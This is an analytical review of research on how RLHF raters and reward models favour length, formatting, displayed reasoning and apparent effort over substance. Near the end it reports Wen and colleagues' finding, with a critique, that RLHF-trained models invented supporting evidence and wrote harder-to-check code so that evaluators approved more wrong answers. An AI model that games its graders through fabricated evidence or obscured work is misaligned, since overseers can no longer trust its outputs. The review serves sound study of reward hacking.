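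Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a milder claim. Compared with a bare answer, the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which is an improvement. False trust, which the study defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47.3%) in the group that saw no explanation. The researchers attribute that result to participants' limited knowledge. Each acceptance rate is also based on only about 100 judgements, so chance could easily shift it by five percentage points.

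The helpfulness ratings are more informative about what raters might reward. Participants most often found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. Arguments on both sides received fewer favourable ratings, but people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. Training on these ratings would favour the one-sided argument.

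### One explanation or three, one citation or five

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw scores for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which counted most towards whether a candidate was a good hire. The researchers told them that the AI could not see this score. Participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again, earning 7.5 cents each time they were right.

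One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. A second group read one line of reasoning leading to the recommendation, and a third read three lines that reached the same conclusion. When participants had the extra score, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Showing reasoning raised agreement by about four points, and adding more made no measurable difference.

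Displayed reasoning also reduced the benefit people got from their own knowledge. Having the personality score raised accuracy by 18.2 points in the group without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. The gains were smaller partly because displayed reasoning had already modestly improved accuracy on the first 20 candidates, when following the AI made sense. But participants who saw reasoning also lowered their agreement with the AI less once they knew it was missing a crucial fact.

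The effect of citations levels off in a similar way. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real links with random links from other people's questions, which could not support the answer.

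Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They hovered over a link to see where it led in fewer than 10% of the answers that had links. When they did inspect a random citation, the gain in trust disappeared. Those answers averaged 7.55 for trust, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not statistically significant. The high score without citations left little room for improvement, and the study did not measure whether the answers were accurate.

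Across these experiments, people rewarded some display over none more consistently than they rewarded extra display. Steyvers and colleagues found that further length also had an effect, but their evidence was stronger for the difference between a bare answer and a short explanation. Given these results, the quiet assistant's one-line reply about the date bug would probably lose to a reply with one paragraph of explanation, but it is much less clear whether four paragraphs would beat one.

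### The labour illusion

Explanations and citations are part of an answer, but displayed effort can raise ratings even when it adds nothing to the result. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) named this effect and tested it with simulated travel and dating websites. In the first experiment, 266 people searched for the same flight on a travel site. Some got results at once, and the others waited 10 to 60 seconds. Half of those who waited saw only a progress bar, while the rest also saw a running list of the airlines being searched and the fares found. Everyone received identical flights and prices.

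On a seven-point scale of perceived value, people who watched the search rated the service 5.36 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the progress bar, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew, but showing the search raised them at every wait length.

In a second experiment, 118 people tried two competing sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them. When the slow site showed the work it was doing, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%. Buell and Norton attribute the effect to perceived effort, which makes people feel they owe the service something in return.

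*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) highlights a later experiment in the same series. Showing the search affected how much people valued the service, but changing how many sites it actually searched did not. The extra searching corresponds to an AI assistant's unseen work.

Showing work can also improve it. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* (Buell, Kim and Tsay, 2017) reports field and laboratory experiments in food service. When customers and staff could see each other, customer-reported quality rose by 22.2% and staff completed orders 19.2% faster. Staff felt more appreciated, so some of the higher rating reflected better service.

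### The same text, streamed or shown at once

Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng studied what happens when the whole answer appears almost at once instead. They used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models, see the answers side by side and vote for the better one. From March 2026, the site sometimes saved money by reusing a stored answer to a repeated question. Fresh answers appeared gradually over a median of 4.3 seconds, while stored ones appeared in full in about 0.3 seconds. The site chose between fresh and stored answers at random.

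For the same prompt, showing an answer all at once instead of streaming it lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points. 265 texts received decisive votes in both formats, winning 57% of them when streamed and 29% when shown at once. Voters were 23 points less likely to call the instant version complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Most of the prompts were common, such as asking for the capital of France, so the effect may differ for unusual or demanding questions.

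This is the closest of these experiments to the comparisons used in RLHF, and its effect is large. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a fall from 57% to 29% corresponds to a drop of about 1.2 points of reward. But a reward model's only input is the text, so it would give both versions the same score and treat the difference as noise. Training therefore could not pass this human bias on directly. Voters also differed on how complete identical wording was, which suggests caution about the reasons raters give.

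The labour illusion is one explanation, because streaming may look like effort. Streamed text may also be easier to follow, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The researchers propose telling half the readers that software sets the pace of the text regardless of the work done. If people were inferring effort from the streaming, this should weaken the effect.

Among answers that all appeared gradually on screen, those that took longer than usual for their length were no more likely to win. The researchers used slowdowns caused by busy servers to estimate that doubling the wait changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 points. Buell and Norton also found no benefit from a longer wait once people could see the work. In a laboratory experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, people judged a chatbot's answers more thoughtful after nine seconds than after two, but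 the delay came before the first word and the writing speed was fixed.

Each doubling of the wait for an answer made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23.1%. The votes did not reflect this effect because a vote compares two answers and cannot measure a delay that affects both. Speed can therefore be invisible help even to someone who has just waited for an answer.

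Length did affect votes. An answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival won 13.9 percentage points more often. But the answers also differed in content, and the longer ones may have contained more useful information.

### A chatbot that displays its intentions

Many chatbots now show a "thinking" panel before they reply. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 234 people who asked for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. One group saw a statement that the chatbot aimed to be empathetic, another that it would rely on expert knowledge, and a third saw no panel. Everyone's final suggestion was generated with the same prompt.

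Each statement mostly improved ratings of the quality it claimed. The empathetic panel raised perceived empathy from 45.8 to 55.6 out of 100 and warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 out of 7. The expert panel raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6. Neither panel significantly affected perceived competence, respect or the desire to use the chatbot again. The panels also stayed on screen for five seconds, while the control group had no such pause, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the words from the effect of the wait.

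Some participants felt that the chatbot had considered their situation carefully, while others found its sympathy fake or patronising. One was disappointed because the panel had led them to expect a more personal answer than the chatbot gave. Displayed care can thus lower a rating if the rest of the reply does not match it.

### From users to paid raters

Most participants were ordinary users or paid online volunteers, and the researchers often chose tasks that participants could not check. Professional raters, by contrast, have written instructions and may know the subject. In the study by Palod and colleagues, the few participants who said they already knew the answer were most accurate, at 80%, when they saw no explanation. Paying for accuracy is a weaker safeguard, since displayed reasoning still swayed the hiring managers who were paid this way.

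Apart from the votes on compar:IA and the choice between travel sites, these experiments mainly measured confidence, agreement or impressions, not which answer people chose. Raters will probably prefer an answer they feel surer is correct, but testing this directly requires asking them to choose between answers. Comparisons of padded and reformatted answers do that, and experiments in which people evaluate RLHF-trained models under time limits come closer to real rating conditions.

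These experiments give reasonable support to a limited version of the first link, that people who cannot easily check an answer tend to give it more credit when it comes with some visible support or sign of effort. The evidence that adding more display keeps earning more credit is weaker. None of the experiments trained a model, so they don't show whether a grader would learn this preference or whether a policy would act on it.

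## Audits of preference data, reward models and AI judges

Researchers have two ways to check whether reward models and AI judges pick up raters' habits. They can measure features of the responses in existing comparisons, such as length or number of headings, and calculate which features are associated with being chosen. They can also rewrite a response to change one feature and see whether its score changes.

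### Correlation and rewriting

The two replies about the date bug differ in length, layout and tone, and in what each assistant did to the code. If raters choose the explaining assistant's reply, their choice alone doesn't show which difference mattered. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student chose Brown for its small classes rather than its place in the alphabet, but the standard Bradley–Terry model treats every difference as an equally plausible reason.

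Collecting more comparisons doesn't separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which the negative responses happen to contain more typos. A reward model that penalises only typos would then seem to penalise negativity.

Rewriting a response to change only one feature gives better evidence of cause, but the language models that do the rewriting often change other things too. Reber and colleagues showed this by having film reviews rewritten to change whether they start with a vowel, which should not affect the score. A review beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

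The solution was to rewrite twice. GPT-4o changed the opening back to "It was great", and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing them gives the right answer, which is no effect. If $y'$ is the version without the feature and $y''$ is the version that restores it, the estimated effect is the average of

$$R(y'') - R(y').$$

This works if the unwanted changes are similar in both directions, which is doubtful for length. A model told to lengthen or shorten an answer may also change its substance by adding or removing facts.

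### Style control

The best-known correlational audit is LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). LMSYS ran Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model a strength $\beta$. Style control adds a term for the look of the two answers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z).$$

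Here $z$ contains the differences in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages, and $\gamma$ contains the weight of each. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore gives a much larger value between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

Length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A weight of 0.249 means that a one-unit advantage in length raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. After adjusting for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

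LMSYS points out that its analysis is observational. Working through a reasoning question step by step, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. The weight for length then partly reflects quality, and the adjusted ranking may penalise a model for explaining things well. Later rankings control for more features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adds loading time. But a regression can adjust only for measured features, and nobody has a direct measure of substance.

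### Features that nobody listed in advance

Style control covers only the features its designers chose to measure. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead used software to find the features. The team converted responses into embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, and trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. The network represents these differences with 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model then put each feature into words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

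Across datasets, raters consistently favored responses that answered directly and on topic, and responses that used structured formatting instead of prose. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), responses with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 percentage points higher. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses written in paragraphs instead of bullet points had a win rate 48 points lower, although an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs.

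The 19-point figure seems to conflict with LMSYS's style control analysis, in which formatting hardly mattered once length was accounted for. One possible reason is that LMSYS also accounts for which model wrote each answer, while Movva and colleagues adjust only for length. If stronger models use more formatting, some of the 19 points may reflect their better answers.

Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that these features cause raters' choices, but that a model can learn a feature whether or not it is causal. The correlations can therefore be informative about reward models even when they are weak evidence of why raters chose as they did. For example, if formatted answers win only because they happen to be better written, a reward model trained on those wins may still learn to reward formatting in answers that are no better.

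This method is poorly suited to finding invisible help. The researchers left out maths, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. With the date bug, the method would probably pick up the four paragraphs of explanation and miss the time-zone fix.

### Five exaggerated features

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to compare graders with people. It studied five features common in AI-generated text: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

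The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Each sycophancy question expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were about research on language technology. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote the exaggerated version to tone the feature down. Four reward models and three AI judges compared the two rewrites.

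Online workers in the United States and Britain who had passed a screening test for AI tasks judged the same pairs for every feature except vagueness. Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. The vagueness questions required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those answers.

| Feature | Reward models chose the exaggerated version | People chose it |
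|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | A little less often than people | About 50% |

Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The AI judges showed a different pattern from the reward models. They chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time and also differed widely from people on length and vagueness.

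The human figures are based on 85 to 98 clear verdicts per feature, so chance could move them by about ten points. The paper's appendix also gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error, but it means readers cannot check how GPT-4o produced the unstructured versions.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' panel liked lists but disliked padding, whereas participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues trusted answers more when the explanations were longer. The different tasks may explain this apparent conflict. Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that a single answer was correct, while Bharadwaj and colleagues showed them a padded answer beside a shorter version of the same answer, which makes padding easier to notice. Raters in RLHF also compare answers side by side, but those answers usually differ in content,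 so padding may be harder to recognise.

### Did the reward models enlarge a human preference?

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with choices on the rewritten pairs. The average correlation across the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, so people slightly disfavoured the features and the reward model moderately favoured them. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations, not their opposite signs. The averages also combine structure, on which people and reward models largely agreed, with length, jargon and vagueness, on which they did not.

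Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the models' preferences in 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, the dataset used to train all four reward models. Raters had chosen the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify modest patterns like these.

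For structure, some of the apparent amplification could come from how choices are counted. Suppose a reward model learned the raters' 65.5% preference exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it would score a structured response $\ln(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$ points higher. If two responses differed only in structure, the reward model would therefore choose the structured one every time. The observed 89.5% rate is thus compatible with a reward model that learned the raters' weak preference without exaggerating it.

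This explanation does not work for length, because the reward models tended to score the padded version higher, while people tended to prefer the unpadded one. More likely, longer answers in the training data often contained more substance, so the reward models may have learned to reward length even when the extra words added nothing. People also disliked jargon, but the reward models scored answers with and without it about the same.

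Even a faithful copy can have a large effect once training optimises against it. With the same KL penalty as in the earlier example ($\beta = 0.5$), a score gap of 0.64 multiplies the odds of the structured response by about 3.6. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy to test this, though they did retrain the reward models to reduce the biases.

### From rewarding length to penalising it

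Length was an early focus of this research. Bharadwaj et al. trace the evidence for length bias to Shen et al. (2023), Singhal et al. (2024) and Dubois et al. (2024), the last of which corrected for it in AlpacaEval, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. Researchers have since added subtler cues. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") as features that reward models can exploit.

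Length and polish can also outweigh accuracy. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. An answer that is too short may leave out something the user needs, so rating it low is not necessarily a mistake. Rating an accurate answer low for bad grammar is harder to justify.

Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found that length had a much smaller effect when measured with double rewriting than in a simple comparison of long and short responses. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method. The result from Bharadwaj and colleagues is compatible with this, since a 60.1% preference for padded answers is only ten points above an even split. The preference looks large mainly because people chose the padded answers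 so rarely.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong answer, a right answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the right answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should pick the right answer over the wrong one equally often, whether or not the right answer is padded.

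The oldest of the five models, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but chose the right answer much more often when that answer was padded. Several newer models sometimes made the opposite error, choosing a concise wrong answer over a padded right one. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

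Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the overcorrected models, was biased against longer responses in the controlled maths test. On RewardBench 2, a general test set for reward models, it tended to give longer responses higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.267. An auditor who relied on that correlation alone would have wrongly concluded that the model was biased towards length.

Whether longer responses score higher or lower thus depends on which reward model a developer uses and how its makers chose the training data. A newer model might not raise the explaining assistant's score for writing four paragraphs, and might even lower it. But this would not help the quiet assistant much, because penalising length does not make the time-zone repair visible.

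### Admitting uncertainty

An honest statement of doubt adds information, so it should raise scores if graders reward every kind of display. Fein and colleagues tested this by starting some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

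All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking correct answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. In a related test, the researchers labeled correct responses as low, medium or high confidence. A well-calibrated reward model should prefer the high-confidence label more strongly on questions it can answer itself. The correlation between this preference and the model's ability to answer was 0.35 for the best model and close to zero for the worst.

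Human preference data contains a similar pattern. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons widely used in RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected won 14 percentage points less often. Responses that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question won 7 points more often. Some of these hedges and questions were probably unnecessary, and raters may have been right to dislike them. Movva and colleagues worry that a reward model trained on such choices could learn to avoid uncertainty altogether.

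A warning that an answer may be wrong is visible when the answer is rated, but much of its benefit usually comes later, when the user checks the answer and avoids a mistake. A grader that penalises hedging therefore discourages the kind of statement that helped readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. These results also suggest that graders reward the appearance of a successful answer, which extra text can strengthen or undermine.

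### When a preference for length or structure is a bias

Length and structure often make a response more useful, so finding that they raise its score does not establish a bias without a standard for what the score should have been.

Bharadwaj and colleagues count a reward model as wrong when it disagrees with the majority of their human panel. This tests whether reward models copy people accurately, but it cannot reveal a bias that both share. By this standard, the preference for structure is the least worrying of the five, because people chose structured answers about as often as the reward models did. But if people overvalue lists, a reward model that copies them accurately will pass the mistake on to the policy.

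Another approach is to test graders on cases where style favours the wrong answer. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built such a set from Arena votes by selecting pairs in which style conflicted with the voters' choice. Five reward models agreed with the voters on an average of 32.8% of the pairs (range 20.3% to 50.7%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These figures come from pairs selected in a way that makes low scores likely, so they don't measure the models' overall accuracy. A grader that always picked the structured response would agree with raters on 65.5% of the Skywork comparisons in which only one response was structured, but on none of the subset in which raters chose the unstructured one. Results on conflicting pairs show that reward models rely on style heavily enough to be misled by it, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

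Fein and colleagues use correctness as the standard in their maths test. They require only that padding not lead a reward model to choose a wrong answer over a right one; the model may still take length into account. This avoids relying on raters' taste, but it requires questions with checkable answers. They acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing, where raters also have the least information beyond how a response looks.

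## Training experiments with learned preferences

Audits examine only the grader. Most experiments that also train a policy measure the length of its responses, which is easy to count. A few address the harder question of whether a model can learn to look right without being right more often.

### Length in early RLHF

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains 19,600 human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack uses technical questions from Stack Exchange and ranks pairs of answers by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies to each message, with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" to produce the worse one. For each set, the researchers trained a reward model and optimised a policy against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard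 reinforcement learning algorithm.

Rewards rose in all three settings, and so did length. To separate the two, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. If $\Delta R_b$ is the gain in bin $b$, $w_b$ is that bin's share of the answers and $\Delta R$ is the overall gain, the share that length cannot explain is

$$\frac{\sum_b w_b\,\Delta R_b}{\Delta R}.$$

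| Setting | Average length in tokens | Overall reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% figure is fragile because the WebGPT answers grew so much that few length bins contain answers from both before and after training. Tripling the KL penalty kept the lengths before and after training closer together, and the shares became 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Length still accounts for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so they had little room to grow.

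The preference data favoured longer answers only mildly. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of comparisons in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. Yet among answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons. The comparisons they predicted confidently tended to be those where the longer answer was preferred, and most of their confident mistakes came from choosing the longer answer when the shorter one was preferred.

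### A reward for length alone

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The reward is highest when an answer reaches a target length $L$ of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated judges built from OpenAI models compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. The table gives win rates, with average lengths in brackets.

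| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A formula that ignored content did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. On WebGPT, the formula led to answers half as long, so the extra 112 tokens under the learned reward added at most two percentage points.

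The last row suggests that length alone does not explain the judges' choices. Picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than the length reward did on WebGPT and RLCD, but those answers won much less often. Removing the KL penalty also lowered the length reward's win rate in those two settings, to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the model has to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. Some of the added length may therefore have been useful. No human raters checked this, and the simulated judges may have had a length bias.

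### Later experiments on length

Response length still grows in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training with GRPO, a more recent reinforcement learning algorithm, doubled the average response of Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the reward to discourage padding left the average at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so a better score evidently did not require longer answers.

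*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in methods that repeat preference training over several rounds. By the third round, models trained with some of these methods produced answers of 2,400 to 3,300 tokens, but their length-adjusted win rates had stalled. The paper's proposed method had the best length-adjusted win rate, with answers of about 1,600 tokens.

Longer answers can also be better. *GIFT* (2025) introduces a training method that produced answers of 4,291 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 2,203 for GRPO. Its length-adjusted win rate was also higher, at 48.8% compared with 35.3%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the method again produced longer answers and a higher adjusted win rate. The statistical adjustment may be imperfect, but these results are hard to explain if training adds only padding.

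The choice of grader also affects answer length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares two ways of labelling preference data, one that uses GPT-4o's judgement and one that always prefers the larger model's answer. Training on GPT-4o's choices produced answers about 200 characters (a few dozen words) longer than the other method did. The paper suggests this is probably because GPT-4o prefers longer answers.

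Even with the same reward model, the amount of length bias depends on how training uses the model's scores. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) found a length bias in methods that learn only which of two answers scored higher, and a much smaller one in methods that use the scores themselves. It attributes this to preference labels leaving too much unspecified.

### Style features inside a model

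Length is only one way for an answer to look helpful. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) looked for a broader shift towards style in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They kept the models' weights fixed and trained an add-on that could strengthen or weaken features at a single layer. The features came from a sparse autoencoder like the one Movva and colleagues used, but applied to the model's internal activity. Each feature had a written description. They trained the add-on on UltraFeedback, a set of responses rated by AI judges.

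A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. Style features concerned things like punctuation, lists and markup, while alignment features concerned things like ethics, safety and honesty. In the 2B model, the add-on increased style features' share of active features by 155%, from 19% to about 50%, and cut the alignment share by 44%. In the 9B model, the style share rose by 256%, from 12% to about 42%, and the alignment share fell by 54%.

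A feature can be active without contributing anything, so Ferrao and colleagues also switched off the add-on's changes to each group and measured the training loss, which is lower when the model fits the preferences better.

| Changes switched off | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |
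| Model without the add-on | 6.99 | 6.09 |

Switching off style features undid 58% of the improvement in the 2B model and about a fifth in the 9B model. More than half of the 9B model's improvement remained with both groups of features switched off. When the researchers trained a new add-on for the 9B model with no access to style features, it reached a loss of 2.62, almost as good as the original. The larger model therefore used style features to satisfy the preferences but hardly needed them.

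A more serious limitation is that the trained models barely worked. The 9B model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on school maths problems fell from 75.7% to zero. The same model scored 77.8% on the maths problems when all its weights were trained on the same type of objective. Ferrao and colleagues think that the add-on, with no KL penalty to restrain it, pushed style features to such extremes that the text stopped making sense. Their result is evidence that preference data rewards style, but it is only weak evidence of what ordinary training does to a working assistant.

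Weaker activity in alignment features does not mean that a model has become less honest. The 9B model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose slightly, from 61.0 to 62.1. A feature that responds to the topic of honesty may become less active simply because the answers discuss honesty less.

### Higher approval without better answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly measured whether the work itself improved, which can't be judged from length or style. They used two tasks with known right answers and people who had too little time to check everything.

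In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, then argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python solution to an algorithmic problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run the program on their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for the problem, 34 on average.

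The researchers started from Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, trained both to imitate good answers, and then applied PPO. For reading, they tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

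For the main comparison, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They earned more for correct judgments.

| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
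| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than chance after RLHF. The last row includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not making less effort.

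The evaluators' comments suggest how the reading model persuaded them. The model already invented evidence before RLHF, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, the invented evidence supported the chosen answer, as when the model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing. Its arguments also no longer shifted from one answer to the other halfway through.

The programs had no accompanying argument, and RLHF made them harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. They also contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first. In one case, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full tests, but its clear structure let evaluators find the mistake. The program written after RLHF passed only 26.8%, yet it passed every test that the evaluator wrote. Evaluators noticed the passed tests, so the model could look more successful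 without explaining more.

### What the reward model could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a serious challenge to these findings. They examined the experiment's code and found that the policy in the reading task received only about the first 482 tokens of each story. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and in 86% to 88% of cases it judged that the story did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but no story.

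Without the full story, the policy cannot learn to answer correctly and the reward model cannot check its answers. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then supplied full stories to both the policy and the general reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward.

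A further run kept the newer model but returned to the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full stories therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy, while switching models or adding reasoning was enough to stop the decline.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, the original team. They point out that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and they say they withheld the story on purpose to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. But the original paper presents its pipeline as standard practice and mentions neither restriction.

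The reward model in the reading experiment never sees the story, which makes it an extreme case of the rater in the theory of partial observation, who sees only a log. The experiment is reasonable evidence of what happens when a grader sees only the argument, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces the same result. The missing text probably accounts for much of the effect's size.

The critique casts less doubt on the programming result than on the reading result. The training code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the human evaluations for either task, so it is unknown whether the corrected reading model's wrong answers were easier to spot.

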